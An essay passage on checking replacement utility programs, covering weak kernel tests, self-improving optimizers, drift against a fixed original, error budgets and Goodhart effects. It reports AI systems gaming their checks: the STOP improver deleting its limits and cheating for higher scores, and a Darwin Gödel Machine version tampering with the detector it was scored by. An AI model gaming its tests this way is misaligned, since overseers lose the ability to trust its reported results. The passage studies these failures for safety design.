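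The models have improved since then. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) tested several models on KernelBench's simplest level. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1 per cent of 56 problems, while the best openly available model did so for 30.4 per cent. The researchers confirmed that 22 of GPT-5.6's kernels were faster than the best existing version, typically by about a quarter.

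Agarwal and colleagues started with 60 problems but left out four, on which the tolerance was too coarse for the size of the correct results and the check couldn't tell right kernels from wrong ones. Two wrong kernels had passed. One appeared to be 1.7 times faster than the original, and for two days they treated it as their best result. They investigated the other only because it appeared to be 283 times faster, which was physically impossible. A separate program that looks for cheating had missed both. Nobody had trained the model to exploit the check, and the kernels came from ordinary random sampling.

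The modest speed-up is more worrying for a utility program, because a replacement that appears to be 1.7 times faster may not attract attention, while one that appears to be 283 times faster will. Agarwal and colleagues now measure each error relative to the size of the correct output, and check properties that the output must have, such as numbers that add up to 1. The railway's designers could similarly check that the score never falls when one more passenger arrives on time and nothing else changes.

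Tests can also reject good programs. Agarwal and colleagues count ten mistakes in their own measurements, two of which had hidden real improvements. Three correct kernels appeared to have errors of 140 per cent because the two programs being compared had started from different random numbers. They found four of the ten mistakes by running a kernel they already knew was correct through the whole procedure.

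### Inputs that reveal a fault

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the tolerance. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) wrote 15 correct kernels and nine with mistakes that language models are known to make. All nine faulty kernels passed a check that used one input size and a fixed tolerance. Sarkar then varied the size and type of the inputs, compared the outputs with a more precise calculation, and set a tolerance for each operation. This wider test caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. With one more pair of kernels added, it gave the same results on five types of GPU.

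Some of the faults, such as a missing constant factor, affected almost every input. The original check missed them because its tolerance was larger than the error. Other faults appeared only at certain sizes. One kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen sizes and 6 of 10 with unusual sizes, but none of 10 with regular sizes. More tests at regular sizes would have increased confidence in the kernel without revealing the fault.

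Sarkar's results show that a faulty program can pass because the tests are too narrow. They don't show how often language models make such mistakes, because Sarkar wrote the faulty kernels deliberately. For the railway, the equivalent of unusual sizes would be days with no passengers, one passenger or exactly as many as a train can hold, and days when a train arrives exactly five minutes late.

### How much a faster part helps

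A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the work. If a part takes a share s of the running time and becomes σ times faster, the whole program saves

s · (1 − 1/σ)

of its time. When Agarwal and colleagues measured complete AI systems, the work that new kernels could plausibly speed up took between 8.9 and 58.2 per cent of the running time. They estimated that the actual saving would be about 1 to 2.5 per cent for large language models, whose most important kernels are already close to the best possible, and 8.6 per cent for a system that recommends products.

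The same rule limits the benefit of a faster utility program. If the railway's simulator took one second to produce a day of traffic and the utility program took one second to score it, making the utility program a thousand times faster would only about double the number of days the machine could examine. The designers would be accepting the risk of a new utility program for that gain. They should measure the utility program's share of the total running time before they look for a replacement.

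### Anthropic's speed-up task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports much larger gains on a recurring test. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

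Anthropic warns against giving the figure of 52 much weight, because the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started with the same code. It shows that language models have become much better at finding faster programs when a person has set the goal and the test in advance.

Anthropic doesn't show how closely the faster code matches the original. It fixed the measures of success beforehand, which prevents a model from choosing an easier standard, but it doesn't describe the correctness checks. They might compare the trained systems' final accuracy, or every number produced during training. Two training programs can produce systems that have the same accuracy but behave differently on particular inputs, so comparing final accuracy would be far too weak a check for a utility program.

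Anthropic also now uses an automated reviewer, itself a Claude model, to check every proposed change to its code. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its website. The reviewer is useful as an extra check, but it would have missed most of those bugs.

### Programs that improve themselves by score

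A language model can also use test scores to improve the program that searches for improvements. *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal*, a forum post, sketched a simple version of this idea more than a decade ago. An optimizer tries to solve sample problems, and a fixed program scores its answers and subtracts a penalty for each step of computing time. The optimizer also proposes new versions of itself, and the system installs a new version if its average score is higher after a further penalty for long code. Without the penalty for length, the highest-scoring optimizer would be one that stored known answers to the sample problems.

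Combining accuracy and speed in one score allows speed to make up for mistakes. With a penalty of one millionth per step, a perfect answer worth 1.00 that takes 200,000 steps scores 0.80, while an answer worth 0.90 that takes 50,000 steps scores 0.85. For a utility program, the designers would do better to require accuracy and compare speeds only among the programs that meet the requirement. KernelBench, for example, counts a speed-up only if the kernel passes the correctness test.

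The post also discusses a possible bug in the scoring program. An optimizer that happened to trigger the bug would get a high score and replace its predecessor, and later versions might learn to trigger it more reliably. The post proposes disconnecting the system from the internet while it runs. This would limit the damage outside the computer, but the system would still install the wrong optimizer.

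Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a working system of this type with GPT-4 in 2023. Its improver is a short program that takes a utility function u, a solution s (usually also a program) and a language model L. The first improver prompts L for several better versions of s, scores them with u and returns the best. The improver receives u as code it can run, with a description that normally includes the source code.

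To improve the improver, the researchers give it a different utility function, which measures how well an improver performs across a set D of tasks:

û(I) = average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks in D

Each new improver is the result of running the previous one on its own code, with û as the goal:

I_t = I_(t−1)(û, I_(t−1), L)

Zelikman and colleagues tested their improvers and didn't try to prove that any change was an improvement. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds. An improver developed on one problem also did better than the original improver on five others, scoring 75.1 per cent rather than 21.2 on one of them and 22.1 rather than 20.6 on another. With two weaker language models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. Individual runs with GPT-4 could also get worse, because an improver that is good at other tasks isn't necessarily good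 at improving itself.

The researchers first put the limits on running time and function calls in the improver's own instructions. In later rounds, the improver deleted those instructions, and in some it tried to get higher scores by cheating. The researchers then moved the limits into the utility function, which the improver could read but was not supposed to change.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar idea to a complete coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software. The agent edits its own code, and the system scores each new version on a set of programming problems. The system also keeps many older working versions, because one with a mediocre score may lead to a better one later. The share of problems the agent solved on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per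 cent.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had not run. One version got a perfect score by interfering with the detection method without solving the problem.

Both systems change the code for a task or the program that improves that code, but not the language model. The researchers choose the utility function or benchmark and don't ask the system for a new one. The systems' successes therefore show that tests can guide a long series of useful changes, but not that tests can keep a goal the same when the program that computes it is changing.

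The Self-Taught Optimizer's method can still be adapted. The solution s would be the railway's utility program, and u would be the program's speed, counted only if its scores matched the original's within a set tolerance on hidden test days. The original program, the tolerance, the test days and the code that compares the scores would all belong in a protected layer like the one Wu and colleagues describe.

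A mistake in the utility program would also be harder to notice afterwards. If the railway machine installs a faulty kernel in its traffic simulator, the designers may see the unchanged utility program give its timetables lower scores. A faulty utility program may give worse timetables higher scores, which would hide the fault from designers who rely on those scores.

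## How small discrepancies add up over many replacements

A replacement can pass its check and still be slightly wrong, and the next replacement may add its own error. How large the total error can become depends mainly on which program the checker compares each candidate with.

### The predecessor or the original

Suppose the railway machine replaces its utility program thirty times, always with a tolerance of 0.02. In one design, the checker compares each candidate with the program it would replace. Each replacement can then change a day's score by 0.02, and thirty changes in the same direction add up to 0.6. A day that the original program scores at 0.2 may end up at 0.8 even if the checker makes no mistakes. With ε at 0.6, the 2ε limit on regret would be 1.2, which guarantees nothing because scores only range from 0 to 1.

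In the other design, the checker compares every candidate with the original. The thirtieth program can differ from the original by no more than 0.02, the same as the first, and the limit on regret stays at 0.04. Two successive programs can differ from each other by up to 0.04, if one scores a day 0.02 too high and the next scores it 0.02 too low, but these differences don't add up over further replacements.

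Thirty errors are unlikely to all have the same sign by chance. If each replacement is equally likely to raise or lower a day's score by 0.02, independently of the others, the total error is typically 0.02 × √30, or about 0.11. But errors in faster programs often have a common cause. To gain speed, programmers may simplify the same slow calculation each time, or round in the same direction.

The Vancouver Stock Exchange in Canada started a share index at 1,000 points in January 1982, and small errors in its calculation added up. After every trade, about 3,000 times a day, the exchange's computer calculated a new value from the previous one and cut off everything after the third decimal place. This lowered the index by about 0.0005 points per update on average, and never raised it. On Friday 25 November 1983, the index closed at 524.811. The exchange corrected the error over the weekend, which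 raised the index to 1,098.892.

Each update lost at most 0.001 points, so comparing each value with the one before would not have revealed a problem. If the computer had rounded to the nearest thousandth, some errors would have been positive and others negative. Over roughly 1.4 million updates, the total error would typically have been about a third of a point instead of 574.

### The price of a fixed reference

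To compare every candidate with the original, the designers must keep the original, protect it and still be able to run it. They can store several copies to guard against damage, but they must also prevent the machine, or anyone else, from editing them.

Running the original program may become harder over the years. If a new traffic simulator records trains in a different format, the original needs a converter to read the data, and a mistake in the converter can change the scores even if the original is unchanged. The original may also need an old operating system or processor. If nobody can run the stored copy, it can't be used as a reference for new outcomes.

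Designers who can't run the original for every check could compare every tenth replacement with it and the others with their predecessors. The total discrepancy could then reach at most 0.20, just before the next comparison with the original. They could also reduce the tolerance at each step. If the kth replacement may differ from its predecessor by 0.02/[k(k + 1)], the first may add 0.01, the second 0.0033 and the thirtieth about 0.00002. The sum never exceeds 0.02, however long the series. But later replacements must match their predecessors almost exactly, so they can gain little speed from approximation.

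### Gradual decline in medical software

Medical regulators have to make the same choice of reference. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied rules that would let a company update a diagnostic program without a separate review of each version. They were worried about "bio-creep", a term from drug testing for a gradual decline over a series of products, each allowed to be slightly worse than the last.

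Under the aACP-Reset and aACP-Baseline policies, an update is acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a set margin worse on any other. aACP-Reset compares the update with the currently approved version, while aACP-Baseline compares it with the first approved version.

One of their examples is ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans. It detected 87 per cent of the blockages and correctly cleared 89 per cent of the scans without a blockage. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. An update that loses 2 points on the first measure and gains 0.1 on the second is acceptable, and so is a later update that does the reverse. Together they lower both measures by 1.9 points. Ten such pairs would reduce the figures to 68 and 70 per cent under aACP-Reset. Under aACP-Baseline, neither figure could fall more than 2 points below its starting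 value.

In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that bio-creep occurred frequently with simple policies of this kind. One reason they give for using aACP-Reset is that each improvement raises the standard for the next version. This advantage mostly disappears for a utility program, because a replacement is supposed to match the original's scores and cannot improve on them.

### When the standard changes too

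In the railway example, the tolerance stays the same and only the reference moves. Drift can be worse if the agent judges each change by its current values and each change alters those values.

Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with an imaginary version of Gandhi. Someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity, so he accepts. The person then repeats the offer. The original Gandhi might be willing to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent of his pacifism, but the Gandhi who then decides whether to stop cares slightly less about pacifism and is comfortable with 90. If each version takes another five pills, he eventually becomes a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have refused to become for any amount of money.

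The railway machine could do something similar without making any errors. Suppose passengers on small branch lines take the longest to simulate. A new utility program gives them 5 per cent less weight and runs faster, which lets the machine find better timetables for the main lines. By the machine's current scores, the gain outweighs the loss, so it installs the program. The next program reduces the weight by another 5 per cent, and the machine now uses the already reduced weight to calculate the loss. After fourteen such changes, a branch-line passenger counts for less than half as much as before. By the original program's scores, the first change or two might have been worthwhile, but not all fourteen.

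An agent that predicts its successors' choices would foresee this. The first Gandhi could refuse every pill, but he would then give up $1 million to avoid a change that might make almost no difference to his behaviour. Alexander suggests that he instead set a limit in advance, such as five pills. He could enforce this by giving his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, an arbitrary choice that people can settle on because it stands out.

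For a utility program, the fence can be a fixed limit on how far any version may differ from the original. A checker enforces this limit, as the friend does in the Gandhi example. Later versions must not be able to change the checker, because an agent running one of them may favour a looser limit, just as Gandhi at 95 per cent would like to move the limit to 90.

### Mistakes in the checks

A fixed reference limits drift only if the checks are right. A random test can pass a bad program by luck, and a proof checker may have a bug. If each of 1,000 checks has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of letting in a bad replacement, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent.

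The choice of reference affects how long such an error lasts. If the checker uses the predecessor, a bad program becomes the standard for the next candidate, which may pass because it has the same fault. If the checker uses the original, it will probably reject a candidate with that fault, and the next good replacement removes the bad program. Until then, the machine may still act on wrong scores. Wu and colleagues note that, in self-improving systems generally, restoring an earlier version doesn't bring back the resources the system has used.

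In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) considered how an AI could keep its goals through a very large number of changes to itself. He compared the problem to designing a chip with 155 million transistors. Engineers cannot repair the chip after they sell it, so they use formal proofs that people guide and machines verify. He pointed out that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, whereas a person checking the longer proof would be too likely to miss an error. An AI might be able to combine a person's ability to design with a machine's reliability in checking.

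*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes the aim as avoiding a significant chance of failure that arises separately with each change, which is more modest than certainty. Suppose a proof checker that never changes has a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a serious bug, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance of any wrong acceptance over the whole series is then at most 0.1 per cent, because all 1,000 checks depend on the same program. But if the checker has the bug, it may accept many bad replacements.

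People in forum debates have argued that the 63 per cent calculation is too pessimistic for statistical methods as well. One pointed out that a flaw in the basic design would affect many changes, so ten good changes in a row are evidence against such a flaw, or at least against one that causes frequent failures. Another thought that a half-finished AI might correct its mistakes as it learned more about its purpose. A faulty utility program could be corrected this way only if something outside it showed what the scores should be, and the original program can do that.

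A third suggestion was to use random processes in which moves towards failure are balanced, on average, by moves away from it. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how well an AI is working, and 0 means permanent failure. If the number starts at 0.99 and its expected next value is never lower than its current value, the chance of ever reaching 0 is at most 1 per cent, even over a billion steps. Other participants objected that this restates what the designers want without explaining how to achieve it. Tests under past conditions can't ensure the balance if conditions change.

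### A budget for errors

Designers can use tests that each have some chance of error and still limit the total, if they make the later checks stricter. Wu and colleagues do this in the Statistical Gödel Machine. They choose a total error probability δ for the system's lifetime and allow the kth check a probability of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

of accepting a change that it should reject. With δ = 5 per cent, the first check gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 and the tenth 0.045. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel when added, and the sum never exceeds δ. The chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the checks are independent. Rejected candidates use up their share of the budget too, so the system can't keep trying until one passes by luck.

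The method also needs tests that remain valid when the results are checked repeatedly, because a tester who stops as soon as the results look good will accept too many bad candidates. One of the tests Wu and colleagues use is based on betting, and applies the same idea of a balanced random process. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets part of it each time that the next comparison will favour the candidate. If the candidate is no better, the money isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tester can therefore check the total as often as necessary and stop once it reaches 1/α. For α = 5 per cent, the tester must turn 1 unit into 20. A tester who bets half the money each time would have 25.6 units after eight clear wins in a row.

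Wu and colleagues compare each candidate with the current system, which would let small discrepancies add up if they allowed a tolerance. Instead, they require each candidate to be strictly better on a fixed measure. If B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A, so the whole series improves as long as every acceptance is correct. That measure can't be the utility program being replaced. However, the same budget works for a different test, in which an error means accepting a program that disagrees with the original too often.

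Suppose the railway's designers want to rule out programs that exceed the tolerance on more than three days in a million, and will accept at most a 5 per cent chance of ever approving one. The candidate in the first check would have to pass about 1.2 million random tests, and the candidate in the thousandth about 5.6 million. The number grows slowly because the chance that a bad program passes falls exponentially with the number of tests.

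The designers can reuse the original's stored scores for a fixed pool of days if they draw a new random sample for each candidate. Wu and colleagues show that these draws are valid evidence even if some days appear repeatedly. The result then applies only to the days in the pool.

A budget can also stop progress. If the designers can never run more than 5.6 million tests, no candidate will be able to meet the standard from soon after the thousandth check. Wu and colleagues prove more generally that if the strength of the evidence from each check is capped, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, even over an endless series of checks.

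Their experiments don't show that the budget is always worth the extra comparisons. In one experiment, the system considered 40 changes per run to a program that calculates areas under curves. When it used only a quick test, it accepted at least one change that was not an improvement in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 runs. With the budget, it accepted no such changes, and the share of tasks solved at the end was 77.7 per cent, up from 75.8 per cent with the quick test. The budget required about nine times as many comparisons as the quick test. But a simpler method, which allowed each check a 5 per cent chance of error, also had no wrong acceptances and needed slightly fewer comparisons than the budget.

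In simulations with noisy results, the budget reduced the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3–4 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect, and it rejected more useful changes than the simpler method did. The designers of a utility program want changes that have no effect on the scores, so these results give little indication of how much harm the budget would prevent there.

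The system also trained an image classifier. It first accepted a change that raised accuracy on a separate set of images from 65.4 to 77.4 per cent. A second candidate, trained from the improved version, looked 0.43 points better during development but did no better on the 25,000 comparisons used to decide whether to accept it, so the system rejected it. Training took about four hours and the comparisons about a minute, which suggests that checking can add little time when each comparison is quick. Two attempts are too few to tell how the method performs over a long series.

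### Which imperfections get worse over time

An agent may also drift because it chooses its changes imperfectly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined how Everitt and colleagues' result changes when the agent is slightly less than perfectly rational.

In their model, an agent gets between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step and discounts later utility by a factor γ. The most total discounted utility it can expect from any step onwards is 1/(1 − γ), or 20 if γ = 0.95. They calculated the largest loss each of four imperfections could cause, measured from step t onwards.

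| Imperfection | Limit on the loss from step t | Example with γ = 0.95 | Grows with time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to ε worse than the best | ε/γ^(t − 1), up to 1/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.1: 0.1 at step 1, 1.2 at step 50, all 20 by step 105 | Yes |
| Utility function wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | ε = 0.01: 0.4 out of 20 | No |
| Predicted probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | ε = 0.01: 6.4 out of 20 | No |
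| Discounting the future too heavily | Depends on the correct and incorrect rates | Correct rate 0.99: about 75 out of 100 | No |

The first loss can grow because the agent gives little weight to distant losses. With γ = 0.95, a loss of 1.2 units at step 50 counts as only about 0.1 units at the start. An agent whose choices may be up to 0.1 units worse than the best could therefore accept a change to itself that loses 1.2 units at step 50. Heavier discounting makes this worse. With lighter discounting, at γ = 0.99, the loss couldn't reach the maximum until step 689.

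If the designers really care less about the future, they have no reason to mind the later losses. But they may have added the discount only to make planning easier, in which case those losses matter in full. Agents with one of the other imperfections still choose perfectly by their own standards, so they never make a change that looks worse to them. They can lose a lot, but being able to modify themselves doesn't increase the loss.

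These are worst-case limits, and an actual agent might lose much less. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any step, that rewriting does not directly affect its utility or the outside world, and that no person can correct it. They also assume that the agent runs forever and discounts the future at a constant rate.

For utility replacement, the most important assumption is that the error in the utility function stays the same size. If each of thirty replacements adds 0.02 to the error, ε rises to 0.6 and the limit in the second row becomes 24, more than the 20 units available. The "no" in the table therefore applies only to a single wrong utility function. Checking each replacement against the original keeps the error within a fixed ε, as the theorem requires.

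The growing loss in the first row also depends on the agent choosing within ε of the best option only at the start. If it still does so at some later step, its loss from that step is at most ε. Repeated checks against the original goal could in principle catch the decline, although finding the best option may be too hard in practice.

### Identical models that give different answers

Even two runs of the same program may produce different outputs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They set it to always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so every answer should have been the same. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

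All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". This happened mostly because the server processes requests in groups, and the size of a group affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. A different order can change the last digits of a sum, as in the earlier example with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that small change can determine which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

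He and colleagues rewrote the relevant kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The change made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

A utility program may vary from run to run if it uses a learned model, for instance to judge how serious a passenger's complaint is. If the original gives 0.700 on one run and 0.704 on another for the same complaint, a check with a tolerance of 0.001 could reject the original as a replacement for itself. The designers have to make the original repeatable, accept a tolerance larger than its variation, or define the reference as an average over many runs.

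Small differences of this kind can ruin the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and learns from the rewards they receive. Developers usually use one program to produce the answers quickly and another to calculate how the model's weights, the numbers it learns, should change. Both programs use the same weights and are meant to give every token the same probability, but the probabilities differ slightly because the programs add numbers in different orders or round differently.

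Small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long answer. If the training program gives each token a probability 0.1 per cent lower than the faster program does, its probability for a whole answer of 1,000 tokens is only about 0.37 times the faster program's. The training method then treats the answers as if a slightly different model had produced them. When He and colleagues left this mismatch uncorrected in an experiment, the rewards collapsed partway through training.

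Developers have tried several remedies. In 2025, the company MiniMax found that the rewards of its M1 model were not rising, and traced the problem to low precision in the model's last layer. Using 32-bit numbers there increased the correlation between the two programs' probabilities from above 0.9 to above 0.99. Penghui Qi and colleagues, in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025), recommended replacing one 16-bit number format with another that has three more bits for the fraction, so its rounding steps are eight times finer. The replacement covers a smaller range of numbers, but they found that it made training more stable.

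Feng Yao and colleagues (2025) left the two programs different and corrected for the mismatch. They multiplied each token's effect on training by the ratio of the probabilities the two programs gave it, capping the ratio so that a few extreme values couldn't dominate. Horace He and colleagues found that a correction of this kind prevented the collapse in their experiment. They also trained a model with two programs that matched exactly, and it learned steadily without correction.

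These cases show that mathematically equal programs can differ enough to change what a system does. They are also a reason to measure the difference where it affects the system's behaviour. A probability that is wrong by 0.1 per cent would pass most tests of a single token, but the learning method depends on the probabilities of thousands of tokens together.

### Errors that a filter leaves behind

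A check removes the faulty replacements it can detect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has argued in a post on drift that the errors left behind are the ones the check cannot detect. A long series of successful checks may then be misleading, because it would look the same whether there were no errors or only undetectable ones.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate programs have a fault, and the check can detect 90 of those faults. It accepts 910 candidates, ten of them faulty, which reduces the share with a fault from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Running the same check again removes none of the ten. If each new program builds on the last, these faults can accumulate because nothing selects against them. Selection may even favour them if skipping part of a calculation makes a program faster and the check doesn't detect the omission.

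Comparing each new program with a fixed original helps catch faults that are too small to detect in one step, because the differences add up. Suppose each program scores the same crowded day 0.004 higher than the last. With a tolerance of 0.02, every program passes a check against its predecessor, but only the first five pass a check against the original. The sixth fails because its score is 0.024 higher than the original's.

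Comparing a replacement with the original program reveals errors only on the outcomes tested. If the tests contain no ferry days, errors about ferries can grow over successive replacements without causing a test to fail. In one forum discussion, a commenter imagined a harmful change that detects the test cases, leaves their results alone and alters all others. Comparing the changed program with the original on those same cases would not reveal the change.

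To find such errors, the designers need new and varied test days, or a proof that covers every day. Even then, comparing only scores can't reveal whether the replacement runs slowly or repeats a mistake in the original.

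## How search for high scores enlarges a small discrepancy

A single replacement can immediately do as much damage as drift can over many replacements. A planning machine searches all the scores for the highest, so if the replacement scores a few bad outcomes far too high, the machine is likely to choose one of them.

### Ten bad plans among 86.4 million

Suppose the railway machine is planning only for tomorrow and knows the weather and the passenger numbers. Each plan then leads to one simulated day, and the replacement can score 86.4 million plans in 24 hours. The original program would give the best of these plans 0.95. The replacement agrees with the original on all but ten plans, which would make most passengers late. The original would give those ten only 0.2, but the replacement gives them 0.99.

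The average discrepancy is 10 × 0.79 divided by 86.4 million, or about 0.00000009, but the machine still picks one of the ten bad plans and loses 0.75.

A million random tests would have an 89 per cent chance of missing all ten plans that reveal the fault. A machine that chose one plan a day at random would choose one of the ten about once in 8.6 million days. If it searched 86,400 random plans, as many as the original can score in a day, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. The extra speed raises that chance to 100 per cent, because the full search covers all ten.

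An average discrepancy of δ over N outcomes allows a single outcome to be wrong by as much as N · δ. To rule out any error above 0.02 among 86.4 million plans, the designers would need an average discrepancy below about 0.0000000002. The 2ε limit on regret therefore requires every discrepancy to be within the tolerance.

Errors that score plans too low are much less harmful than errors that score them too high. If the replacement gave ten random plans a score of 0, the machine would lose something only if the best plan was one of them. Even then, it would choose the best remaining plan, which is probably almost as good.

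Averaging a timetable's scores over many days doesn't help if the timetable triggers the same fault every day. With the faulty waiting-time formula, for example, a timetable that gathered exactly 65,536 passengers on one platform each day would seem to cause hardly any waiting.

### The optimizer's curse

Small random errors also make the chosen option look better than it is. Suppose every timetable is worth exactly 0.80, and the replacement adds a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each score. The highest score among 100 timetables will be about 0.825 on average, and the highest among 100,000 about 0.844. The chosen timetable is still worth 0.80 in both cases, so the larger search only increases the overestimate.

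James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Even if the estimates are right on average, the estimate for the option that looks best is usually too high. This does no harm when all the timetables are equally good, but the machine could waste money if it paid for new trains based on the 0.844.

The machine can correct for this if it knows how large the errors usually are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the true utilities and the errors are independent and both follow normal distributions. If the errors average zero, the expected true utility of an option with score s is

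m + (s − m) · v / (v + w)

where m is the average true utility, v is the variance of the true utilities and w is the variance of the errors. Suppose the true utilities have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05. The fraction is then 0.01/0.0125, or 0.8, so a timetable with a score of 0.90 is worth about 0.82 on average. The correction lowers all high scores in proportion, so the machine still chooses the same timetable. Under these assumptions, a higher score always means a higher expected utility.

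With other kinds of error, a correction can improve the choice. *Embedded Agency* describes a case where the error has a fixed, large size and is equally likely to raise or lower the score. For the railway, suppose every timetable is worth between 0.45 and 0.55, and the replacement always adds or subtracts 0.3. A timetable that scores 0.82 must then be worth 0.52, and one that scores 0.23 must be worth 0.53, so the machine should choose the one with the lower score.

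Such corrections work only if the machine's assumptions about the errors are right. If the designers don't know about the ten bad plans, they won't include those plans' scoring errors in the distribution, and the machine will treat 0.99 as a slightly optimistic score for an excellent plan.

### Goodhart's law

The optimizer's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. The law is usually stated as saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. These mechanisms tend to appear one after another as the search gets stronger.

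Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form, is the optimizer's curse. Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal usually go together but raising the measure doesn't help the goal. For example, a fast program for scoring a railway might estimate punctuality from the number of trains standing at platforms on the hour. The machine could then raise its score by holding trains at platforms, which would make passengers late.

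In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches outcomes so unusual that the measure no longer works. A replacement fitted to ordinary days may be accurate on all of them but badly wrong on a day when every train in the country runs through one station. Adversarial Goodhart requires someone or something to manipulate the measure. If a plan paid station managers according to the punctuality figures that the program reads, the managers would have a reason to falsify them.

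*Embedded Agency* warns that extremal and adversarial failures may not show up at all while the search is weak. A replacement that works well in a trial search of 1,000 plans may therefore fail in a search of 86.4 million.

### How few errors are enough

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study how accurate an imperfect value function must be to rule out the worst result. They call a function catastrophic if optimizing it ever more strongly brings the true value down to its lowest possible level. They prove that one wrong score can be enough to make a function catastrophic in a finite world where no outcome is worth a perfect 1. A check on 86.4 million plans would therefore have to rule out even a single disagreement.

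In one example, an agent at a railway junction can make either of two trains turn off the straight line. If both turn, they crash.

| Trains that turn | True value | Faulty value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The second | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The first | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One way to model a search of strength k is to make the probability of each outcome proportional to e^(k · score). With k = 0, the agent chooses at random and gets an average true value of 0.5. With the faulty scores, the average falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50, whereas it would rise towards 0.9 with the true scores.

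The danger is smaller if many outcomes are perfect. Suppose 1,000 plans are worth exactly 1 and the others have at least two different values. A catastrophic function must then get at least 1,001 plans wrong, because it has to lower all the perfect ones and raise one of the worst. But Cross and colleagues also prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, any check that allows discrepancies above its tolerance on some share of outcomes will let some catastrophic function through, however small the tolerance and the share are. The proof constructs such a function by adding a very narrow spike to the true function at the worst outcome, along with some smaller changes.

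These theorems show that such functions exist, but as Cross and colleagues point out, they don't show how likely training is to produce one. The function with the spike is contrived, and there is no particular reason to expect an ordinary programming mistake to single out the worst outcome. The designers would need to know what large errors look like and how often they occur.

### When large errors are rare enough

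The effect of search depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Under a normal distribution, an error above ten standard deviations has a probability of about one in 10^23. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x³, one error in 1,000 exceeds 10. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

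Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write an option's score as its true utility V plus an error X. In one of their models, the agent picks at random among the options that score above some threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, independent of V and more prone to extreme values than V is, raising the threshold eventually brings the average utility of the chosen option back down to that of an ordinary option. This happens because nearly all the extreme scores come from ordinary options with huge errors.

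The average utility instead keeps rising with the threshold if V has no upper limit and the errors are independent of V and have sufficiently light tails. Most of a very high score then comes from utility rather than error.

It matters here that the errors are independent of true utility. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true utility, but only middling options have any error. In the railway example, the replacement would be exact for very good and very bad timetables and unreliable for the rest. However high the score threshold, most timetables above it would then be middling ones whose errors had raised their scores.

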